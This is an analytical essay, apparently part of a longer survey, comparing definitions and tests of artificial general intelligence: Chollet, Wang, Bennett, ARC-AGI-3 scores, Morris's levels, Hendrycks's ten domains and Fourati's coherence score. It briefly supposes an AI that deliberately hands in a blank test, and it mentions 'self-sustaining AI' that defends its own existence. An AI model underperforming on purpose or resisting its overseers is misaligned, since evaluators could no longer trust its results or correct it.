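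One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems right. Most people would call it intelligent when a doctor recognises a rare disease after thirty years of practice, but the diagnosis counts for little under Chollet's formula because the doctor has so much relevant experience. Chollet can reply that they are admiring expertise, which is a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. That distinction is reasonable, but ordinary usage doesn't require it.

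### Wang: adapting without enough to go on

Pei Wang, as Xu reports, considers an information-processing system intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the future may not resemble the past, and resources are insufficient when there is too little time or memory to consider everything relevant. A system with these limits has to decide what to ignore and what to forget. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, never has to make these decisions because its computing power is unlimited, so it is not intelligent by Wang's definition.

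Wang has also built a program on this principle, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes NARS as working without rigid axioms, drawing conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and refining them as more comes in.

According to Xu, an adapting system's internal state changes in certain directions, and its observed performance tends to improve as long as the environment stays fairly stable. Xu also loosens Wang's condition for plain intelligence from "insufficient" resources to "limited" ones, so that ordinary machine learning qualifies. For *general* intelligence, Xu also requires an open environment, where nobody has fixed in advance which problems will come up and old regularities may stop holding. Limited resources are always insufficient in such an environment, so Xu's definition of general intelligence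 is close to Wang's definition of intelligence.

By this definition, thermostats and calculators are not intelligent, because they never get better at anything. A bacterium may be, if it can learn. Xu holds that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence only while they train, which would mean that AlphaZero was intelligent during training but not afterwards.

Language models are harder to classify. Their makers usually fix their internal settings before release, which should disqualify them under Xu's rule. But a model can work out the rules of a new game while playing it, and play better by the end. Even with the same settings, it has new information to work from and its performance has improved, which seems to satisfy both parts of Xu's account of adaptation.

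Wang adds a realistic condition missing from Chollet's formula, which doesn't penalize computing time. However, Wang doesn't supply a scale for measuring intelligence. Under Xu's looser version, any neural network in training is intelligent, and the definition gives no way to measure how intelligent it is.

### Bennett: the artificial scientist

Bennett adopts Wang's emphasis on adaptation but objects to the way Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, attributes intelligence to software. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the hardware that turns it into behaviour and the environment that determines what counts as success. The greenhouse robot's code, for example, would achieve nothing in a washing machine. Bennett calls judging software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes. The objection is also technical, because Chollet's quantities rest on the length of the shortest program, as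 does the *K* of universal intelligence, and that length depends on the choice of reference machine.

Bennett therefore describes the whole system at once. A task consists of a body, an environment and goals, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This avoids weights but leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, AlphaZero cannot fetch a stick and a dog cannot play Go, so neither counts as more adaptable. Bennett also wants the measure to include how many examples a system needs and how much energy it uses.

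Learning from few examples is connected to breadth. Bennett imagines two people who learn to mend a table from the same three demonstrations. Both can now mend tables, but the faster learner, other things being equal, will also be able to mend something the slower one can't, such as a chair. The condition is needed because a machine with built-in knowledge of carpentry would also learn to mend tables quickly. Chollet's *P* accounts for such built-in knowledge.

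Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A scientist is a sensible benchmark because scientists work on questions nobody has answered yet, so nobody can have given them the answers. An artificial scientist would have to decide which questions matter, then plan and carry out useful experiments. Bennett infers that it needs autonomy, agency, motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between gathering knowledge and using it.

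Bennett's list includes motives, which Chollet's formula leaves out. The addition is plausible, since an experimenter with no preferences would have no reason to run one experiment rather than another. But the list does not require the agent to choose its own motives. A researcher whose employer assigns her to study malaria can do excellent science, though she chose neither the topic nor her curiosity.

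### Built-in skills and built-in goals

A digger wasp stocks its nest by following an evolved routine. The routine is impressive, but in Chollet's terms nearly all of it belongs in *P* (priors), and it doesn't help with any other task. Xu is stricter and holds that even a brain-like structure is not intelligent if it only repeats fixed responses to stimuli. By these standards, the greenhouse robot is no more intelligent than the wasp.

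Suppose the programmer now adds a small learning routine, so that after a week of readings the robot can predict how fast each tray dries out and water accordingly. By Xu's definition, this robot would be intelligent, but it would still lack general intelligence because its programmer chose in advance the only kind of problem it will face. The three hard-coded values are unchanged, and they don't count toward its intelligence in either version.

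Adaptation does need a goal to give it a direction, though. Without the goal of keeping the seedlings moist, no change in the robot's watering would count as an improvement. Xu writes that the change in a system's internal state is "not fully arbitrary" because the system has goals to achieve. Neither Wang's definition nor Xu's excludes a goal that a programmer wrote, so the seedling-loving polymath can meet these definitions as long as it learns unfamiliar things from little evidence.

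Built-in goals are harder to separate from built-in skills than this suggests. A newborn's liking for sweet tastes is a preference, but it also carries the information that sweet things tend to be nourishing. A designer could go much further and give a robot a "liking" for standing beside dry trays with its valve open. Calling that a value would hide the fact that the designer had solved the problem. Chollet's *P* could in principle be used to tell the difference, because a preference counts as prior knowledge to the extent that it contains the solution.

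### Testing the idea: ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published a test along with the definition, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. He designed the test to control for priors and experience so that scores would reflect learning. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist, and each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

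That control weakened as models improved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on the successor test, ARC-AGI-2. The model received the colours as numbers, and its instructions did not mention the test or which colour each number represented. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The Foundation infers that the model had already been exposed to a lot of ARC data. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. A model with a high score may therefore have an enormous *E* that the score does not reveal.

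ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The games have no instructions, letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, and it designed the private ones to be harder and different in kind.

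*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities tested and connects it with an agent's "own intrinsic drive". This overstates what the test measures. The model learns from the standard prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it only has to work out what counts as winning. A machine with completely fixed values could be excellent at this kind of goal inference.

Scores depend on how many actions a player takes when first encountering a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the amount of reasoning before each move doesn't affect the score.

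Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everybody who got stuck.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on one of the private sets in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% on the same set with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

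OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about the set-ups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model officially scored only 7.8% because the test discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize answered that identical conditions keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize's argument makes sense for comparing companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

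The adapter also adds no knowledge of the games, unlike some other aids. Researchers at Duke University built a supporting program around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. The program raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The program's designers evidently supplied part of the skill.

Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still separate people from machines after machines could finish the games. But it found that leading models usually need about as many actions as people once they have learned how a game works. This counts against Bennett's forecast that models like GPT-4, which owe their ability to sheer scale, will always struggle with novelty, if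 Astra is such a model.

Astra looks less efficient by other measures. Its best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses the equivalent of less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. So Astra is probably still far behind humans by Bennett's standard, which includes energy. Counting actions also doesn't measure a model's prior knowledge. The novelty of the games is supposed to keep *P* small, but nobody can inspect a model to confirm that it does.

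Newer models have since closed most of the remaining gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score also came with an adapter. Other recent models scored much lower, with Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October.

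ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Despite public claims that Astra is an AGI, ARC Prize does not think it has met this definition, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite endings, and much of life has neither. It had warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the result is impressive but regards the robustness of the ability as the key open question. This caution is justified, because a definition that includes "any skill" covers every kind of task, and ARC-AGI-3 samples only one. However, the test was designed to expose weakness in learning new skills efficiently, and the best models no longer show that weakness.

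### Are people general?

Chollet and Bennett both use people as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake because people are not general either. They say evolution made people good at what survival required and left them unable to notice what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Ordinary computers play far better, so Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

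They also argue that a system with finite energy that tries to master infinitely many tasks can devote almost none of it to each, so a specialist will outperform it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its makers concentrated on proteins. They conclude that the AI that predicts protein shapes should not be the same one that folds laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. Such a system can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the label "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark.

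Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. This answer works against that version of the objection, because a very modest computer with unlimited time and memory can also carry out any computation, so generality in this idealised sense is too easy to achieve to be worth much.

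A better reply concedes that people can learn only a sliver of all possible functions. Almost all of those functions are patternless, like an endless table of random numbers, and the only way to learn one is to memorise its entries. Failing to do so is not an important limitation. A library can be large even though it holds hardly any of the books that random typing could produce. The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, but that matters only if the patternless problems count as much as the rest. Losing to a computer shows a limit to how well Carlsen plays chess, which is separate from how broad his abilities are. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly what most researchers mean by "general".

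Their own proposal also requires broad generality. A system that could learn any human task, and surpass people at it, would easily satisfy most definitions of AGI. "Specialised" describes what the system would do after learning, and a collection of separate specialists, each limited to one job, would not be adaptable in the required sense. Building specialists may still be good engineering advice, but results on ARC-AGI-3 give it little support. The best entry in the 2026 competition for purpose-built systems scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, well below the leading general-purpose models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that competition entries run under strict limits on computing power, so the comparison is uneven.

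The objection to using human performance as the standard is stronger. ARC-AGI-3 stops giving extra credit just above the human baseline, so it can hardly distinguish between models that have passed that baseline. A measure of learning speed would have no such ceiling, but it would still need a list of things to learn. The definition of SAI includes tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", a word that Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define.

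## Matching human abilities or human work

Many of the best-known definitions of AGI use people as the standard, which Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop doing. Some definitions require a machine to do the work that people do for pay, while others require it to have the mental abilities that people have. A machine can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other, because it may do a job well without the abilities an employee would bring to it, and many clever people would do most jobs badly.

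### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer every step, and "outperform" sets the bar above human level. "Most" is less clear, because work can be measured by hours or by wages. Suppose care work takes up 60% of a country's working hours but earns only 30% of its wages, and office work accounts for the rest. A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at all of the office work but none of the care work would be an AGI if work is measured by wages (70%), but not if it is measured by hours (40%).

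The definition matters because OpenAI's charter attaches a promise to it. If a "value-aligned", safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI's account of what counts as success varies. *Our vision for the future of AGI* explains AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission without defining AGI.

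Morris and colleagues find two problems with the charter's definition. Some abilities that seem part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, though they might contribute indirectly to sales of books or films. A system also produces no economic value until somebody deploys it. A program barred by law from practising as a solicitor would produce no legal work of economic value, however well it could do the job. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a system by what it could do.

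Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had already made the same adjustment. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, Nilsson first required AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only the ability to automate those jobs, partly because many of them will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Several later definitions would exclude the last two because they are physical.

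MIRI suggests that one could turn this into a real exam by listing the economically important jobs and writing a vocational test for each, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a bit "unfair", since probably no single person could pass a long list of such tests. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train itself much faster. If the important thing is being able to train for any job, the exam results are only evidence of an ability to learn, and a machine with every job already programmed in would pass without having that ability.

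The research group Epoch AI provides good evidence on how current models do at actual work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

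Epoch's work is a tiny and unusual part of the economy, so these results cannot show how well models do at "most" work. But the charter requires a system to outperform people, and the best models did not match them here. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Their 17-point difference on these tasks suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model does a job.

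### Levels instead of a finishing line

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, including OpenAI's and the Turing test, before they drew up their grid of generality and performance. From these they took six principles. A definition should:

- concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses;
- cover both generality and performance;
- require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
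- count potential, whether or not anyone has deployed the system;
- use realistic tasks that people value;
- describe a path with several stages.

The grid looks like this, with examples from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
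| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at mathematics and getting facts right, so they were "emerging" overall.

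Morris and colleagues also use the grid to classify other people's definitions. They match level 1 to some researchers' claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, level 2 to Shane Legg's description of AGI as a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, and level 4 to OpenAI's definition. Two people who disagree about whether a machine is an AGI may be thinking of different levels.

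"Competent" is more demanding than it sounds because it compares a system with people who have the skill. If one adult in a hundred can write software, a system that matches the median programmer is better at it than about 99.5% of all adults. A typical person has never learned to program, read an X-ray or translate Portuguese, and so would not reach level 2 across most such skills. When Morris and colleagues discuss testing, they use an easier standard, under which a tester can show that a system is not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Those tasks are far fewer than the tasks that some people are skilled at, and they fit the idea of human-level ability better.

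They don't supply a list of either kind. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, and they leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass. They think the share would be very high but probably below 100%, because people's performance is uneven too. In the notation used earlier, they fix the threshold *θ* for each level, but not the tasks or how large *G(θ)* must be.

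### Ten domains of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues provided a list of tasks two years later in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They say explicitly that their definition concerns human-level minds, not economic effects. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions.

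Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on, to decide which abilities an adult has. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of mental test and using statistics to find which results rise and fall together. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains of the AGI definition to a list of 16 broad abilities, from which the group removed six physical or sensory ones.

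Each domain carries 10 points, and an AGI would score 100.

| Domain | An example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
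| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
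| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each score is a sum of smaller ones. GPT-5 got its 7 for reasoning from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, and half marks for induction. It got zero for "adaptation", which means inferring a sorting rule from feedback about right and wrong answers. Newer models do something very similar on ARC-AGI-3, so that zero is probably out of date.

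The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone who wants a score must judge whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach because a fixed automatic test usually covers only part of the ability it is meant to measure. Two careful graders may therefore arrive at different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept. An earlier version of their paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

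The most striking entry is the zero that both GPT-5 and GPT-4 get for storing long-term memories. Neither model could learn something and still remember it days later. Users get around this by putting whole document collections into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because they are inefficient and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. The adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 looks like another contortion.

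Newer totals are hard to find. The website for *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 was released in 2025, so its score of 57% does not represent the current state of the art.

### Why the average matters

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would be a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different way of combining them.

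Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. In people, mental abilities depend on one another, and a weak working memory, for instance, can hold back reasoning. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages. If *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the domain scores as fractions of 1, then for any exponent *p* other than 0

*M(p)* = ((*s₁*^*p* + … + *s₁₀*^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

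*M(p)* is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. *M(p)* becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of all ten scores) at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M(p)* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

Three invented systems show the difference (all figures in per cent):

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
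|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one domain, 0 in nine | 10 | 0 | About 1 |
| 60 in nine domains, 0 in one | 54 | 0 | About 23 |
| 54 in all ten | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The arithmetic mean does not distinguish the second system from the third, although the second lacks an entire faculty. The geometric mean falls to zero if any one score is zero, so it gives the same score to a system that is fairly good at nine things out of ten and one that can do only one. The coherence score distinguishes all three systems.

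On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (the figure in the earlier version) to 24%. GPT-5's result depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. The harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, which is impossible if one is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. This changes the averages, although Fourati describes it as too small to affect the scores. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but the replacement raises it to 16%. If Fourati had used one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 39%, and the coherence score would have been about 36% instead of 24%. No memory test is precise enough to show which replacement value is right.

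Fourati also considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its coherence score more than doubles, to about 55%. GPT-5's zero for memory storage therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between its 58% mean and its 24% coherence score. Whether that penalty is fair depends on how badly the missing ability limits the others.

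As a check, Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, 10% and 18% for different versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests don't share a scale and the puzzles mainly test reasoning, which is only one of the ten domains. Human cases also count against strict averages. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Someone who can't read or write at all would have a geometric mean of zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that this person has no general intelligence.

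The choice of average affects only how far a system seems to be from AGI. All of these averages reach 100 only when every domain score does, so GPT-5 fell short of AGI on every one of them.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported the same day that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model qualified as AGI. Brockman made a somewhat softer claim in an interview with the analyst Ben Thompson. According to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in some sense the AGI era had already begun. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, then said that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Jensen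 Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that he had said so before.

Neither of them named a definition or a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, the body associated with the field's conferences and journal, therefore checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For two of the older proposals, including Turing's, the paper could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence.

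Some of those tests would be hard for any language model to take. The "coffee test", for example, requires a robot to enter an ordinary house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and make a cup. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight of them as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Marcus cited these tasks in his response to Huang.

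The comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model, more capable than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. Astra formalised and verified the proof. The AGI Society notes that an ability spread over several systems is not necessarily an ability of Astra. This seems right for a claim about one model, but a company that wants to automate its research will hardly care how many models the work requires.

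Musser collected the views of three researchers, who disagreed because they defined AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. He argues that those models were already general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. They had only learned to predict the next word, but doing that well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that it makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible. In effect, this sets the threshold *θ* very low. Morris and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this argument that a model which can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough in the relevant sense.

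Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's models don't qualify. He says a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. This is the efficiency view from the previous section, but with a standard that no human would meet. Bach may be describing what intelligence could achieve rather than setting a minimum, but then his description does little to show that current models fall below the minimum.

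Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, says that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is odd as a criticism, because a machine that could do whatever a leading researcher asks, and do it faster, would be close to passing an employment test for researchers. The complaint about creativity is more serious, and it agrees with Epoch's later finding, from testing a newer version of Astra, that models tend to reuse existing ideas in research.

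Brockman's claim looks premature under the charter's own definition. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell well short of Epoch's employees at Epoch's work, so the original probably did not outperform people at most of the work they do for pay. Under the level 1 standard, the claim is true, but AI had already met that standard several years earlier.

### Which people, and do the internals matter?

Anyone who compares AI with people has to choose which people. MIRI's exam is too hard for any one person, and "competent" in the grid means as good as somebody who has trained. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "a well-educated adult", but they explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They give no scores for actual graduates, so it's unclear how far below 100% an ordinary educated adult would fall, or how GPT-5's 57% compares. Burnell and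 colleagues make a similar complaint about AGI measurement in general, saying that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Human tests can also be misleading when given to machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that people designed these tests to tell human beings apart, and assumed that everyone who sits them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner, for example, does not check whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in fancy dress as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing clear paragraphs but none for a task such as supplying the missing letter in "do_r". Literate adults don't have that combination of abilities, so an exam that only asked for essays would have given the wrong impression of what GPT-4 could do. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet Davis's objection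 by testing simple abilities separately, including many that an ordinary exam would assume.

Researchers also disagree about whether results are enough. Morris and colleagues argue that they are, because what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it really thinks, and matters more for its effects. They add that scientists have no agreed way of detecting something like consciousness in a machine, though they allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make it practical to measure processes too. Hendrycks and colleagues are less satisfied with results alone and want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have or relies on other strengths to get its results.

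People use workarounds too, such as a detective's notebook, but a detective who forgot the whole case every night and had to reread the notebook each morning would get slower as the case went on. Hendrycks and colleagues predict a similar problem for models with large working memories and no lasting ones. If they are right, a long enough test of results will reveal the weakness without anyone inspecting the mechanism. The two sides then disagree mostly about how long and varied the tests should be. A real difference remains only for machines that would match people on every test anyone could run, like Block's machine with its table of replies. Morris and colleagues would count such a machine as an AGI, while someone who identifies intelligence with learning would not.

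### Value judgements in the definitions

All of these definitions depend on somebody's view of which abilities are worth having, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence*. We can add to their examples. Measuring economically valuable work by wages would count a nanny's childcare but leave out a parent's. Under general knowledge, Hendrycks and colleagues include naming the president of the United States and discussing the stance of figures in Greek sculpture, and they concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. They also weight all ten domains equally, so auditory skills, including a sense of rhythm, count as much as all of reasoning.

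*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites a 2023 account by Attard-Frost that defines intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which agents, their surroundings and the people who measure them construct together. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent a machine is without saying who is asking and what they care about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more democratic and participatory ways of deciding what kinds of machine intelligence to pursue.

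The critics are right that someone has to choose the tasks, but once people agree on a task, whether a given machine can do it is a factual question. Some results also hold under nearly any choice of weights. GPT-5 had full marks only for mathematics and for reading and writing, so its weighted average could reach 100% only if the other eight domains had zero weight. No plausible set of values would have made it an AGI by this definition. Psychologists fixed the list of human abilities without AI in mind, but adapting the tests to machines and weighting the results involve new choices, and Aguilera Briones makes the practical demand that authors disclose them.

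The choice of definition matters more as machines improve, which helps explain why the arguments have become louder. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that definitions which agree while machines are far from AGI will naturally diverge as machines get close. He was replying to critics who see so much disagreement as a sign that the term never meant anything. In 1990, no machine met the definitions "does most paid work", "learns as quickly as a person" or "matches an educated adult", so researchers had no need to choose among them. Now a model can meet one and fail another. Irving's reply is a good defence of how the term was used in the past, but a claim that AGI has arrived, or a contract that depends on the date, is still unclear unless somebody says which definition applies.

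### What they ask about a machine's own values

People's values shape these definitions, but none of the definitions directly sets requirements for what a machine values or where its values came from. The greenhouse robot fails them all because it can do so little. The seedling-loving polymath could meet them all if its abilities are broad and good enough, even though a programmer fixed its only final goal.

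The polymath's values could matter in one indirect way. A test measures ability only if the test-taker tries, and the polymath might hand in a blank paper if it saw no benefit to the seedlings. Morris and colleagues' principle of counting potential suggests that it would still be an AGI, but a tester would have trouble proving it. OpenAI's definition would be harder to meet, because a machine that refuses to work does not outperform anyone.

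The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" comes closest to a requirement about goals, but a machine can work without supervision towards a goal that someone else has set. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, and which they think could arrive before or after AGI. Their ten domains include a test of whether a system remembers preferences and applies them without a reminder, but the preferences are the user's. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performing when prompted is enough. If it is, a language model that does nothing until a user types a request could score 100%.

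## What makes something an agent, and whether an AGI must be one

Even if a language model that waits for requests can be an AGI, it is less clear whether it would also be an agent. The rough definition of an agent used so far leaves open what counts as sensing, acting or having a goal.

### Agents and ordinary programs

In the 1990s, people who worked on "autonomous agents" often had to explain how these differed from ordinary computer programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions and then proposed their own, which has five parts:

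- The agent is situated in an environment and is part of it.
- It senses that environment.
- It acts on the environment over time.
- It does so in pursuit of its own agenda.
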